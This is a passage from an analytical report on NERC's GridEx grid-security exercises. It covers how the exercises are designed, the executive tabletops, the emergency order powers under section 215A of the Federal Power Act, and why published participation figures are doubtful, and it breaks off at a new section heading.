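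Planners also choose how hard to make the exercise for their own colleagues. A planner who knows that the satellite phones don't work may avoid an inject that requires them, especially if the chief executive is watching. Another may include it because she has been asking for new phones for three years. The second planner's company will record more failures, though it has used the exercise better. A simple count of failures is therefore a nearly meaningless measure of readiness, even when averaged across all participants.

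By contrast, the organisers of Locked Shields, the annual cyber defence exercise of a NATO-affiliated centre in Tallinn, control the whole exercise. They give the defending teams the same systems and attack those systems live. They also score and rank the teams. For the 2026 exercise, the SANS Institute was preparing a working power generation system with close to 70 physical control devices and 100 virtual machines, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*. Sixteen teams would defend it, and a mistake could throttle a turbine or open a breaker in front of them.

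The Locked Shields teams face much the same attacks on the same equipment, so the organisers can learn something about the teams by comparing their scores. They can see, for example, that one team found an intruder in ten minutes and another in two hours. But the equipment belongs to the organisers, so the scores are little help in judging whether a team's employer has a current contact list or enough staff to run its substations by hand. The approach also limits how many teams can play, because each extra team needs equipment, attackers and judges. Sixteen teams would be a small fraction of the organisations that play GridEx.

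The Department of Energy's Liberty Eclipse falls between these two designs. Utilities send teams to Plum Island, off Long Island, New York, to defend equipment that closely resembles their own. Months beforehand, a red team, which plays the attackers, designs the attacks from current intelligence. Homeland Security News Wire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid* lists four kinds of attack: noisy and unskilled, stealthy and skilled, criminal data theft, and wanton disruption. The defenders face real malicious activity, which a GridEx inject can usually only describe. But they work away from their own control rooms and without most of their colleagues.

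Putting the government in charge would not by itself make the results comparable. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs Cyber Storm, a functional exercise for many industries. In the March 2022 edition, players worked on simulated attacks against their own organisations while sharing information with others, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After Action Report* (2023). It was the first Cyber Storm to count as the national cyber exercise that Congress had required. It had the same basic difficulty as GridEx, because the scores of a bank and a chemical company responding to different attacks can't sensibly be compared.

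The E-ISAC could get some comparable results without giving up local adaptation by asking every organisation to include three or four identical injects at fixed times and record how long each response took. For example, everyone might lose their telephones at 11:00 and have to reach their Reliability Coordinator by another route. Schools similarly use shared questions to compare pupils who have sat different versions of a test. The results would still be rough, and companies would have to trust the E-ISAC not to publish a ranking. Planners would also know the shared injects in advance and might rehearse their players for them.

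### What planners said went wrong

The planners' own complaints have been more practical. After GridEx VI, they said materials had reached them late. This matters more in GridEx than in a centrally run exercise because, once the materials arrive, local planners still have to choose the events, check them with engineers, agree on some with the neighbours and brief everyone who will deliver them. If the events list arrives a month late, they will probably use more of the generic injects, and the exercise will lose the local detail it was designed to provide.

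Planners also found the events list too complex for small utilities. The list has to cover companies with power stations, high-voltage lines and several control centres, so many of its events don't apply to a small distribution utility. Someone there still has to read them all to find the ones that do. A large utility can give this job to a team, but at a rural cooperative it may fall to one person who also has other IT work.

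Planners also reported that the cyber injects were too simple for some organisations and too hard for others. If an inject is a page of computer logs with signs of a break-in, specialists at a large utility may find the intruder in minutes and spend the rest of the morning waiting. Two general IT staff at a small utility may not notice anything unusual, so their planner will have to tell them the answer, and neither group will learn much. The usual remedy is to write several versions of the same inject, and the organisers had already offered a choice of skill levels in 2019. But extra versions lengthen a list of injects that small utilities already find too long.

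Almost any utility's staff can understand a physical inject, such as a report of gunfire at a substation, and the difficulty is deciding what to do. A cyber inject often tests first whether players can understand it.

No single solution can address all these complaints, because large utilities want more detail and harder technical problems, while small ones want less to read. Earlier delivery would help everyone, but it would leave the writers less time to include new kinds of attack. For GridEx VIII, the E-ISAC chose to keep the full exercise for those who wanted it and also offer shorter versions.

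### GridEx VIII and its shorter versions

The planners of GridEx VIII built the scenario around an invented country called Beryllia. This avoids a diplomatic quarrel, as well as arguments with players about whether Russia or Iran would really attack in this way. The name may be adapted from Locked Shields, which has for years used an island state called Berylia, with one "l", as the country its teams defend.

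Utilities had long practised for gunfire at substations, but the 2025 scenario included drones, which fences and locked gates don't stop. A guard who sees a drone may not know whether it is about to attack, is taking photographs or belongs to a hobbyist. A local planner can use this uncertainty by starting with a single sighting and letting the security desk decide how many people to alert.

The sporting event is also useful to planners because a utility can't move its date, it draws police away from substations, and it puts television cameras in front of any power failure. Planners whose companies serve no stadium could still use it, because an emergency in one city can take away the mutual aid crews that everyone else was counting on. Military threats add a question of priorities. If a utility has only enough power for either a military base or a hospital district, its operators need to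 know who decides, and players who ask will probably find that it is someone outside the company.

SANS also offered players a certificate that they could use towards the continuing education requirements of many security and disaster response certifications, though not towards the separate hours that NERC-certified system operators need. This is a small inducement, but it may help a manager justify taking staff away from their normal work for two days.

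GridEx-in-a-Box, with its short lists of ready-made injects, was the E-ISAC's main response to the complaints from small utilities. For example, the planner at a cooperative that has twenty staff and buys all its power might take six events from the physical scenario, replace the name of the substation, and run the exercise in a morning. She wouldn't need to read about attacks on power stations, because the cooperative doesn't own any.

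Graham points out that even organisations that missed the November dates can use these materials. This helps a utility that was dealing with a storm that week, but the utility loses the chance to play alongside other organisations, which it can't reproduce by itself. If the cooperative plays in March, a planner has to stand in for its neighbours and its Reliability Coordinator, and she will usually answer the phone faster and more helpfully than a real Reliability Coordinator would during a regional emergency.

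The ready-made tabletop requires even less work. It would suit Cedar Fork's dispute over the infected computers, because the main question is who has authority. The loss of Cedar Fork's telephones would be a better subject for the full exercise. The tabletop is still a reasonable first step for a utility that has never held an exercise, because there is little point in timing a response that nobody has agreed on.

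These formats seem to have attracted small utilities. NRECA, the national association of electric cooperatives, reports in *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill* that 77 cooperatives joined in 2025, after 35 registered in 2023. It describes all of GridEx as a tabletop exercise, which shows how easy the formats are to confuse.

GridEx-in-a-Box might produce results that are easier to compare than the full exercise's, because its injects come ready-made and a planner with little time has good reason to leave them unchanged. If fifty small utilities used the same six injects without changes, the E-ISAC could learn which ones most of them handled badly. It would need to know which injects each utility had used and whether the planner had altered them.

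## The executive tabletop and the emergency powers it rehearses

Players in distributed play face some problems that their own company can't solve. Cedar Fork, the invented utility, can ask its neighbours for a spare transformer, but it can't make them give one up. It also can't close the airspace over its substations or decide what electricity should cost when the market's computers are down. The executive tabletop is for the people who could solve these problems, or who would have to ask the President to.

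### Who attends and how the day runs

NERC invites people from the industry, mainly chief executives of utilities and leaders of the Reliability Coordinators and market operators. It also invites senior officials of the US and Canadian government departments responsible for energy, security and defence.

Several of the chief executives also sit on the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC). Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII simulation exercise tests electric power industry’s response to threats* describes the council's mission as coordinating how the industry and the federal government prepare for and respond to national-level incidents.

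In a crisis, much of this work happens on conference calls. After a large hurricane, for example, the council's members tell senior officials at the Energy Department how much damage they have found and what is holding up their crews. An official may then be able to get a road reopened or a ship unloaded. After an attack, the officials could also tell the executives, for instance, what the intelligence agencies know about the attacker's next targets. But the council has no authority over the grid. It can't tell an operator to open a switch, and its members can commit only their own companies.

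The tabletop alternates between plenary sessions, in which everyone hears the next part of the scenario, and breakout sessions, in which smaller groups discuss it before reporting back. The tabletop has too many participants to do without the small groups. If all of the roughly 230 people at the 2023 tabletop had spoken in turn during six hours of plenary, each would have had about a minute and a half.

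Outside facilitators lead the discussion. They can press for a clear answer more easily than the hosts can. A NERC employee may hesitate to tell a chief executive whose company funds NERC that he has avoided the question, and the chief executive may hesitate to say the same to an official whose help he will need one day.

The tabletop used to overlap with distributed play, so a chief executive who attended could not play her own part at her company. Staff there might need her to approve a public statement or the shutdown of a power station, and a deputy had to guess what she would decide. After GridEx V, the E-ISAC gave the tabletop its own day. Chief executives can now do both, and they come to the tabletop having seen how their companies coped.

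NERC counted almost 200 people from 88 organisations at the GridEx VI tabletop and about 230 people from 75 organisations at the GridEx VII one. The average per organisation rose from just over two people to about three. Elsewhere, NERC's report on GridEx VII gives a figure of over 100 executives and officials. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure covers only those who were there to speak for their organisations, while the higher one also includes advisers, observers and exercise staff, but this is a guess. Only the higher figure should be compared with the one for GridEx VI.

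### Four acts and a month of crisis in GridEx VII

The tabletop of 16 November 2023 simulated more than a month of crisis in four acts. In the first, control centres lost the data links between them. The links normally carry new readings every few seconds, which a Reliability Coordinator combines into a picture of its whole area. Operators can still telephone when the links fail, but a call gives them only a few numbers, which may be out of date by the time they have written them down.

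The safe response is to send less power over long distances and keep more power stations running in reserve. No company can decide this alone, because a utility that cuts its imports changes the flows on other companies' lines. The Reliability Coordinators have to agree on new limits and on who provides the extra reserves. If the fault lies in a telephone company's network, they also need that company to repair the grid's circuits before other customers'.

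In the middle two acts, a technical failure became a crisis that the industry and the federal governments had to handle together. During such an attack, the hardest decision is who goes without power. Each utility has a plan for disconnecting its own customers, but it can't decide that another state should lose more power so that a port or military base in its own territory can keep working. A Reliability Coordinator can spread the cuts across its area on technical grounds, but it has no mandate to decide that the port matters more than the other state's factories.

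Once the attack eases, the same dispute resumes over what to restore first. Utilities set restoration priorities with state and local authorities, according to a report summarised by the American Public Power Association, while a national ranking of critical infrastructure is still unfinished. Two utilities could therefore each follow a sensible local plan that counts on the same spare transformer. Someone with authority over both utilities, or whom both trust, then has to decide which one gets it.

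In the last act, a month after the attack began, the electricity markets were suspended. In much of North America, an operator such as PJM runs an auction to decide which power stations run and what they earn. If its computers fail, it can still telephone stations and order them to run, but nobody knows what to pay them. A gas-fired station has to buy fuel every day, so its owner can keep obeying such orders only while its credit lasts. The operator can't simply invent a price, because FERC approves the market's rules and every company that buys or sells power would be affected.

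Two real cases show how much the price matters. In February 2021, Texas regulators held the wholesale price at its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for several days to attract supply. Brazos Electric, a large cooperative, soon filed for bankruptcy with a bill of about $2 billion. In June 2022, the Australian market operator suspended its spot market for nine days and paid generators under rules it had already prepared. The GridEx VII scenario lasted much longer, and prices that companies can tolerate for nine days may ruin some of them over a month.

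Participants in this tabletop reconvened in late March 2024 and agreed on its recommendations. Daily Energy Insider reported that these covered backup voice and data communications, ways to operate during prolonged market disruption, and coordination between the federal governments and the industry.

### Grid security emergency orders

When voluntary coordination is too slow or companies disagree, the US government can give orders. Congress created this power in December 2015, about two weeks after GridEx III. A transport law, the FAST Act, added section 215A to the Federal Power Act (Department of Energy, 2018). The section lets the Secretary of Energy order emergency measures after the President declares a grid security emergency.

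The U.S. Code defines two kinds of emergency. One is a direct physical attack that seriously harms the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. The other is the same harm caused by a malicious electronic act, an electromagnetic pulse, or a geomagnetic storm, in which solar activity disturbs the earth's magnetic field and damages equipment. Imminent danger of either also qualifies as an emergency. Hurricanes and heat waves do not qualify, regardless of how much damage they cause.

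Critical electric infrastructure means the parts of the bulk power system whose loss would harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The law also protects defence critical electric infrastructure, which is equipment that supplies a defence facility chosen by the Secretary but belongs to somebody else. The National Governors Association (2026) describes it as a subset of the country's critical energy infrastructure. It can include an ordinary local line to a base, which NERC's standards for the bulk power system usually don't cover.

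The President declares the emergency by giving the Secretary a written directive or determination that identifies it. The Code of Federal Regulations requires nothing else for the declaration, so a President could act before an attacker knew that anyone had noticed the danger. The President must promptly inform the relevant committees of Congress.

The Secretary may then order whatever measures he judges necessary to protect or restore reliability, without prior notice or a hearing. Neither the law nor the department's procedures list these measures. *Grid Security Emergency Orders*, the Department of Energy's proposed rule of December 2016, said responses would have to fit the circumstances. If intelligence agencies expected an attack, for example, the Secretary might tell utilities to postpone maintenance and put staff in important substations. During the attack, he might order them to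 keep certain sites supplied, and afterwards he might change the sequence in which they restore power.

The Secretary can give such orders to NERC, to the Regional Entities, and to any owner, user or operator of the protected infrastructure in the United States. Utility Dive reported that an order lasts at most 15 days, though the Secretary may reissue it if the President authorises each renewal. A crisis as long as the one in GridEx VII would have needed at least one renewal and probably two. The Secretary can't give orders to a Canadian company, so the Canadian authorities would also have to act if the emergency involved a line across the border.

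The law requires the Secretary, as far as the emergency makes this practicable, to consult the ESCC, FERC, the governments of Canada and Mexico, and the bodies and companies that might receive an order before he issues it. Inside the department, the Emergency and Incident Management Council makes recommendations to him, but he makes the final decision and may depart from the usual steps if time is short. A utility may therefore help design an order or learn of it only when it arrives. If the order is unworkable, the utility can ask for clarification, but it needs to notice the problem quickly.

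Utilities want consultation mainly because a reasonable-sounding order can have bad effects that only local engineers would foresee. Suppose Cedar Fork's customers want 900 megawatts and its Reliability Coordinator tells it to cut 150. The company spares hospitals and other critical sites, which use 300 megawatts, and rotates the cut among districts that use the other 600. Each district loses power for six hours a day. The Secretary then orders Cedar Fork to keep supplying an army base and the neighbourhoods on the same lines, which use 100 of those 600 megawatts. The remaining districts now have to absorb the whole cut, and each loses power for just over seven hours a day.

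The law treats the cost of such an order in two ways:

- If the order protects the supply to a defence facility, the owner or operator of that facility has to pay the full extra cost. For Cedar Fork, that would be the army.
- If it protects other critical infrastructure, companies first have to recover their costs through their normal rates or market prices. FERC must create another way to recover them if the costs were substantial and prudent and could not reasonably be recovered otherwise.

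Neither rule compensates the districts that spend an extra hour a day without power. A company with little cash may also struggle under the second rule, because it has to pay for fuel and overtime before FERC decides.

The law also limits a company's liability for following an order. If obeying the order requires the company to break another rule, such as a NERC standard on how heavily it may load a line, it has not committed a violation. The law gives similar relief from environmental limits, for example when a power station has to run longer than its permit allows. It does not protect a company that carries out an order in a grossly negligent way.

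### What an order would say

Congress gave the department 180 days, until June 2016, to write procedures. The department proposed them that December and finished them in January 2018. The power was almost two years old and still had no final rules when executives met for the GridEx IV tabletop in November 2017.

In their comments on the proposal, APPA, LPPC, NRECA and TAPS urged the department to discuss with the industry and NERC, as soon as feasible, what kinds of orders it might issue. Early discussion would help because a control room can safely carry out an unfamiliar order only after someone has calculated its effects, and many of their members have few engineers to spare in an emergency. An order such as "Keep the base supplied" leaves operators to work out which lines they need and what they can disconnect instead. Operators could start within minutes on an order that named the substations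 and the sequence of steps, if engineers had studied it in advance.

Executives at successive tabletops agreed that the Secretary had the power to act, but they were less sure what an order would require a company to do, how he would consult companies during an attack, and how they would recover their costs. The final rules set out who could receive an order and how the department would handle consultation and requests for review, but they left the content of an order to the Secretary's judgement at the time.

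The Department of Energy amended the rules in January 2020, two months after GridEx V, but the changes were administrative. Its *Administrative Updates to Personnel References* (2020) recorded which officials would review compliance filings and send out the letters needed to carry out an order. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary would still issue the order. The amendment addressed none of the executives' main doubts, and it is hard to see any influence from the tabletop in it.

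Experience has not settled these doubts either, because no President declared a grid security emergency in the first ten years of section 215A. The department has many times used an older power, section 202(c) of the same Act, which needs no declaration by the President. It has used it to keep power stations running through storms and heat waves and, since May 2025, to delay the closure of ageing coal plants. This has given the department practice in writing orders to power companies, but mostly simple ones telling a particular station to keep running. An order to share a shortage between a city and a military base would be much harder to write.

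### The GridEx VIII tabletop

In the scenario for the tabletop of 20 November 2025, drones attacked a nuclear power station and a transformer station, and operators had to disconnect a large number of customers, as Unmanned Airspace's *NERC* reported. The GridEx VIII scenario also included a heat wave, according to Developments Today's *War-Gaming the Grid's Worst Day*, a reworking of an IEEE Spectrum article. With air conditioners running and visitors in town for a sporting event, the grid had little spare capacity even before the attack.

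A large nuclear reactor supplies about 1,000 megawatts and shuts down if its connection to the grid fails. It still needs electricity to cool its fuel, and diesel generators provide this until the outside supply returns. Operators therefore have to restore power to the station early, while customers are still without it, even though the station may not supply the grid again for days.

Executives also found that guidance on drones differed between agencies. The Department of Homeland Security had published advice on equipment for detecting them, but participants were still unsure what they could legally install. Some detectors intercept the radio signals between a drone and its pilot, which can break wiretapping laws. Participants also wanted clear guidance on restricting flights over critical sites. The following month, Congress expanded the authority of state and local police to deal with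 drones, but it did not give utilities permission to bring one down.

NERC recommended that the ESCC and the Reliability Coordinators improve their communication processes so that they can keep coordinating in a large-scale emergency, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*. This was the most important organisational finding. Both have been preparing for such emergencies for years, but information reaches them by different routes. Control rooms report to their Reliability Coordinator, which deals with its neighbours. Chief executives hear from their own staff and talk to the government through the ESCC.

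Poor communication between the two could do harm in both directions. Suppose a Reliability Coordinator plans to disconnect the area around a port for two hours. Chief executives who have not heard about the plan assure the Energy Department on an ESCC call that the port will have power, and the navy sends a ship there. Or suppose officials warn the executives that they expect a second wave of drones that night. If nobody tells the Reliability Coordinator, it may allow power stations to shut down for repairs just before it needs them.

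North America has fewer than twenty Reliability Coordinators, so the ESCC could keep an up-to-date list of contacts and agree with them in advance on what each side reports and how often. The two sides would also need a way to talk when ordinary telephones fail, because an attacker who can cut the data links between control centres might also cut off an executive conference call.

NERC also recommended that American and Canadian defence installations work with the industry on a shared understanding of how reliable their electricity supply needs to be. If utilities and bases still lack that understanding ten years after Congress passed section 215A, the Secretary may have to issue an emergency order without knowing which loads on a base are essential. In the Cedar Fork example, the base might need only 20 of its megawatts for urgent work, and the company could leave the rest in the rotation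 with other customers.

### What executives can test by talking

Discussion is a good way to find out that two people have made incompatible assumptions. If a utility executive expects the army to guard her substations and a general expects her to hire guards, a facilitator can expose the misunderstanding with one question, before any equipment is lost. Findings of this kind include the confusion over drone guidance, the weak link between the ESCC and the Reliability Coordinators, and the lack of an agreed price for electricity in a suspended market.

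The tabletop can't test how quickly the participants would reach these decisions, and the usefulness of an emergency order depends largely on how quickly it arrives. The Reliability Coordinator's engineers have to tell their managers what they need, the managers have to reach the ESCC or the department, and officials have to persuade the White House. After the President signs, the Secretary has to approve an order and the department has to get it to the right control rooms. Even at fifteen minutes for each of these handovers, of which there are about six, the order would take an hour and a half. NERC's standards give operators at most thirty minutes to relieve the most dangerous overloads, so in the first hour of a surprise attack, the Reliability Coordinators would have to act on their own authority. Orders would be more useful before an attack, if there were a warning, or during the days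 of shortage afterwards.

Executives also decide more easily when nobody has to live with the result. A chief executive may say in a breakout group that she would black out her own city to protect the wider grid. In a real emergency, the mayor would be calling her and her lawyers would want the order in writing. An official may promise a quick presidential decision that he has no power to deliver. Some participants probably hold back because their regulators, suppliers and competitors are in the same room. The tabletop also lets participants get to know each other, which may be what helps most in a real crisis, but many of the senior American officials who attended in November 2023 had left office by the next tabletop, after a change of president.

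The E-ISAC could test some of this by sending control rooms a mock emergency order during distributed play. Planners could time its delivery, and operators could work out whether they could obey it. This is harder because the executives meet on a separate day, after the players have gone home, so nobody can carry out what they decide. But the Energy Department could write the order in advance and have the E-ISAC add it to the events list for the second day of play. The executives could begin the next morning with the operators' questions about it.

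## How many take part, who is missing and how they are counted

NERC published two attendance figures for the 2023 executive tabletop, even though it was a one-day event with a guest list. Participants in distributed play are much harder to count because they work at hundreds of sites and most deal only with their own company's planner. The E-ISAC knows which organisations have registered, but it has to ask them afterwards how many people played. The number of organisations is therefore fairly reliable, but the number of players is much less so, and NERC has arrived at it in at least three different ways.

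### Organisations from 2011 to 2025

| Exercise | Year | Organisations | Change from the previous exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx I | 2011 | 75 or 93 | |
| GridEx II | 2013 | about 230 | at least doubled |
| GridEx III | 2015 | 364 | up by more than half |
| GridEx IV | 2017 | about 450 | up 24% |
| GridEx V | 2019 | 526 | up 17% |
| GridEx VI | 2021 | 293 | down 44% |
| GridEx VII | 2023 | 252 | down 14% |
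| GridEx VIII | 2025 | more than 370 | up 48% |

The figures for the first two exercises are uncertain. Ledesma's account in Security Magazine gives 75 organisations for 2011, but a NERC chart adds up to 93. The chart may include organisations that only observed, though this is a guess. Accounts of GridEx II (2013) also differ, but its total must have been below that of GridEx VII (2023), because RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report* (2024) describes the 252 organisations in GridEx VII as the lowest participation since GridEx II. Either way, participation grew steeply until 2019 and then fell sharply.

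The pandemic explains part of the collapse. GridEx VI took place in November 2021, when many office staff were still working from home and utilities had good reason not to gather off-duty operators in a training room. But the total fell again at GridEx VII in 2023, when participation should have recovered if the pandemic had been the only cause. NERC expected attendance to rise when it began planning that exercise, according to RTO Insider's *E-ISAC* news page.

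Two other causes mainly concerned organizations other than utilities. First, the E-ISAC now requires registrants to be members. Utilities can join for free, but a sheriff's office or a transformer manufacturer may not qualify, or may not think membership is worth the trouble for one exercise. Second, fewer government bodies registered.

The number of utilities rose between 2021 and 2023 even though the total fell by 41, so the number of other registrants must have fallen by more than 41. NERC's forecast was therefore right about the utilities.

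This makes the second drop a less worrying sign of the industry's interest, but the drop probably meant that more planners had to play the roles of the state police or the gas supplier themselves.

The count also depends on what NERC treats as one organisation. According to RTO Insider, NERC mapped GridEx VIII participants by state and province, and placed companies that operate in several of them at their headquarters. American Electric Power, for example, has utilities in eleven states, but if it registered once it would appear as a single participant in Ohio. In a state with few participants on the map, participating companies based elsewhere may therefore serve most customers. Mergers also reduce the count, even when the number of players stays the same.

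### How 4,302 players became 15,487

Published player counts seem to show that GridEx lost more than half its players in 2021 and then grew ninefold in four years.

| Exercise | Published number of players | How NERC arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| GridEx V (2019) | 7,000 | People who registered |
| GridEx VI (2021) | 3,000 | Players reported by the organisations that answered a survey |
| GridEx VII (2023) | 15,487 | The average from 70 survey answers, multiplied by all 252 organisations |
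| GridEx VIII (2025) | 28,000 | An estimate |

These figures measure different things. The 2019 figure counts registrations, so it misses anyone who played without registering. A control-room operator who only takes calls from her own planner, for example, has little need to register. The 2021 figure leaves out all players at organisations that did not answer the survey. The 2023 figure includes an assumed number of such players.

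Earlier figures are uncertain as well. When NERC released its report on GridEx IV, Daily Energy Insider reported that 6,500 people took part. NERC later gave the number as 6,000.

The 2023 estimate starts from the after-action survey, which the E-ISAC sends to planners after distributed play. Of the 252 organisations, 82 (33 percent) answered it. Seventy of them gave a number of players, averaging about 61. Multiplying the unrounded average by 252 gives NERC's figure of 15,487.

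Working backwards, the 70 organisations must have reported about 4,302 players between them. The other 11,185 players, or 72 percent of the total, belong to 182 organisations that gave no number at all. NERC assumed that these organisations fielded as many players on average as those that answered. The total is very sensitive to that assumption:

| Average at the 182 other organisations | Their players | Total for GridEx VII |
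|---|---|---|
| The same as respondents (about 61) | 11,185 | 15,487 |
| Half as many (about 31) | 5,593 | about 9,900 |
| A quarter as many (about 15) | 2,796 | about 7,100 |

If the others fielded half as many players, the published figure is more than 5,000 too high. If they fielded a quarter as many, GridEx VII was about as big as GridEx V.

The lower totals are more believable than the published one. Planners who ran a large exercise have more to report and probably have colleagues to help with the questionnaire. Planners whose company registered but sent only three people, or dropped out because of a storm, have less reason to reply. The bias could also run the other way, because a very large utility might struggle to collect numbers from dozens of sites before the survey closes, but this seems likely to affect only a few companies.

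A few large utilities can also distort the average. Suppose five of the 70 respondents had 500 players each. They would account for 2,500 of the 4,302 players, and the other 65 would have averaged only 28. If no other participant was as large as those five, the total for the whole exercise would be about 9,300. NERC could reduce this problem by estimating large and small utilities separately, or at least publish the median next to the average.

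The number of players per organisation is another reason for doubt. The 2017 and 2019 figures work out at roughly 13 or 14 players per organisation, and the 2023 figures at 61. Some of that increase may be real, since the membership rule probably removed organisations that used to send one or two people. But it's unlikely that the typical organisation's team grew more than fourfold in four years, and the new method of counting is a simpler explanation for most of the rise.

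NERC's public statements did not explain how the participation figure was estimated. Its press release for the report, *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*, gave the figure as "more than 15,000 participants" without indicating that it was an estimate. *GridEx VII Lessons Learned Report*, a presentation to Texas utilities (Sythe, 2024), listed "15,000 individual participants" directly below the count of organisations, as if the two figures were equally reliable. RTO Insider stated in the subheading of its article on the report that individual participation had grown.

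GridEx may have grown between 2021 and 2023. The closest comparison counts only the players whom survey respondents reported, about 3,000 in 2021 and 4,302 in 2023. That is an increase of about 43 percent, whereas the published figures imply that the exercise became five times as large. Even the smaller increase could mean only that more planners, or planners at larger companies, answered the second survey.

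The figure of 28,000 for GridEx VIII needs the same caution. Spread over 370 organisations, it comes to about 75 players each, up from 61. If NERC used the same method as in 2023, the increase is strange, because the newcomers were largely small utilities and should have lowered the average. If 252 organisations had again averaged 61 players and about 120 newcomers had averaged 20, the total would have been just under 18,000. A total of 28,000 would mean that either the established participants brought far more people than before or large companies made up more of the survey's respondents. If NERC counted differently, the figure can't be compared with the one for 2023.

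Better numbers would take very little effort to collect. Every lead planner has to know roughly who is playing to run the exercise, so the E-ISAC could ask for a headcount at the end of the second day, separately from the long questionnaire. It could also ask for an expected number at registration and use that for anyone who didn't reply later.

### Who was missing in 2023

No state energy office registered for GridEx VII. These offices write their states' energy security plans, and in many states they advise the governor during a fuel or power shortage. They may, for instance, arrange for fuel truck drivers to drive longer hours than the law normally allows, so that a hospital's generators keep running. A utility that practised asking for such help in the exercise had a colleague stand in for the energy office.

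No company that deals only in gas or only in water registered either. The NERC press release does mention partners from gas and telecommunications, and WaterISAC, the water industry's counterpart to the E-ISAC, says that water and wastewater utilities took part. All of this can be true if the gas and water participants were companies that provide more than one service. Many large utilities sell both gas and electricity, and some cities run their power and water through one department.

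But a combined utility is a poor substitute for a separate gas company. Its gas and electricity managers work for the same chief executive, who can settle a dispute with a phone call. A power station that buys gas from an independent pipeline has only a contract to rely on, and the pipeline may owe the same gas to another customer.

Planners who answered the survey also reported working with a median of two outside organisations during the two days of simulated attack. The invented script for Cedar Fork needed eight: a supplier, the police, the E-ISAC, the Reliability Coordinator, the Department of Energy, the governor's office, the FBI and other utilities with spare transformers. A utility with no power station needs fewer, but even a small one would normally have to deal with the police, its power supplier and whoever runs the transmission lines.

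Only 7 percent of respondents, about six of the 82, reported any coordination with water or wastewater facilities. According to WaterISAC, the E-ISAC's planning team had aimed to involve the water sector in the exercise and had written opportunities for this into the scenario. The share was still lower than the team had expected, and respondents struggled to coordinate with outside organisations.

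Local planning probably explains much of this. A planner can invent a burst water main in ten minutes. To involve the real water company, she has to find the right person there, explain GridEx, agree on a time and write injects that make sense to both sides. If she is behind with her own events list, she will drop the water company first, because her colleagues won't notice its absence.

A long blackout would show how much the water and electricity industries depend on each other. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, and many keep only a few days' fuel for their backup generators. Many power stations need water for cooling. If a restoration plan leaves a pumping station without grid power until the fourth day, the power station that was supposed to supply it may shut down for lack of cooling water.

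These survey results come from a third of the participants, so they share some of the uncertainty in the number of players. But the planners who answered were likely the more active ones. If so, the 170 who didn't answer probably coordinated with even fewer partners, which would strengthen the finding.

In 2023, the typical respondent worked with two of the 251 other organisations taking part. This weakens one of the best reasons for joining GridEx, the chance to practise with others.

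### How much of the industry takes part

NERC's registry of companies that must follow its standards has roughly 1,600 entries. With 252 participating organizations, GridEx VII appears to have reached about 16 percent of them. The same calculation gives 23 percent for GridEx VIII, although NERC has recently been adding smaller solar, wind and battery plants to the registry, which lowers the percentage even if participation stays the same.

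Both percentages are crude. Participants that aren't on the registry, such as government agencies and small distribution utilities, inflate them, while companies that hold several registrations lower them. An owner of ten wind farms, for example, may have registered a separate company for each but would probably join GridEx only once. Even if each of the 252 organisations had held three registrations, which is a generous assumption, they would have covered less than half of the registry.

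Coverage was far higher among the organisations that control the grid. According to Sythe, all 17 Reliability Coordinators and all six Regional Entities took part in 2023. Every part of the North American bulk power system was therefore represented by the organisation with authority over it. A utility anywhere could have planned a call to its real Reliability Coordinator, even if neighbouring utilities had stayed away.

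A third measure is the share of customers whose utility takes part, which could differ greatly from the share of utilities that do. In 2017, 168 investor-owned utilities served 72 percent of American electricity customers, while nearly 2,000 municipal and other public utilities served about 15 percent. If most of the large companies take part, GridEx could cover most customers even with nine in ten utilities absent. NERC could calculate this share from its registration list and public data, and outsiders would learn much more from it than from the number of organisations.

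### The recovery in 2025

The 48 percent rise in 2025 came largely from small companies. SecurityWeek (2025) quoted Michael Ball of the E-ISAC as saying that participation by small and medium-sized utilities had risen 70 percent. It also reported that the new ways of taking part contributed to the overall growth. Ball and Graham both pointed to more Canadian participants.

The change is clearest among electric cooperatives. By NRECA's count, the number taking part rose from 35 to 77, and those 42 cooperatives account for about a third of the exercise's overall growth. But the United States has close to 900 electric cooperatives, so more than nine in ten did not take part.

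The federal government was shut down for the six weeks before 12 November, a period when federal planners would normally have been checking their final materials. Participants told RTO Insider before the exercise that the shutdown had not affected it, though a utility would learn only during play whether the official it expected to call was still working through a backlog.

How far participation has recovered depends on which earlier exercise it is compared with. GridEx VIII was much larger than GridEx VII, but only about as large as GridEx III ten years earlier and 30 percent smaller than GridEx V in 2019. However, the 2019 total included organisations that the membership rule now excludes, so the number of utilities may have come much closer to its old level than the total did.

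Small utilities add more to the number of participants than to the share of customers covered. The average cooperative serves about 25,000 customers, so the 42 extra cooperatives would together serve around a million, compared with more than three million electricity customers for Con Edison alone.

But small utilities are targets too. In November 2023, the month of GridEx VII, the electricity and water department of Littleton, Massachusetts, learned that Chinese hackers had been inside its network for about 300 days. The department has around 15,000 customers, and a utility of that size is unlikely to have a team that can spot such an intruder. It therefore needs to know whom to call when someone else spots one, and even a short exercise can teach it that.

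### Whether a larger count means better preparedness

The rise from 252 organisations in 2023 to 370 shows that the E-ISAC made the exercise easier to join. The total doesn't measure how much those organisations practised, because it counts GridEx-in-a-Box and the full exercise together. If 100 of the 370 had chosen the lighter formats, 270 would have played the full exercise, hardly more than in 2023. NERC could resolve this by publishing a separate count for each format.

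Even a count of full participants would be weak evidence about readiness, because utilities choose whether to join. A company with a capable security manager and an up-to-date emergency plan is more likely to volunteer than one with neither. If participants later handled a real attack better than other utilities, the exercise might have helped, or they might have done better without it. Some companies also join partly for the testing credit and would otherwise have held a different test.

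The strongest argument for a larger count is that each new participant gives its neighbours another partner to practise with. That doesn't apply to a utility that runs its injects alone in March, though the total still includes it.

Some companies also benefit just from taking part. A small utility that has never rehearsed an attack will probably learn more from its first morning than Con Edison learns from its eighth GridEx. For example, it may find that its phone number for its Reliability Coordinator is out of date. The 77 cooperatives probably include many such utilities. In 2027, NERC can see how many of them come back and which format they choose, which will make it easier to judge whether they learned enough to want the full exercise.

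## How lessons are collected and whether they are acted on

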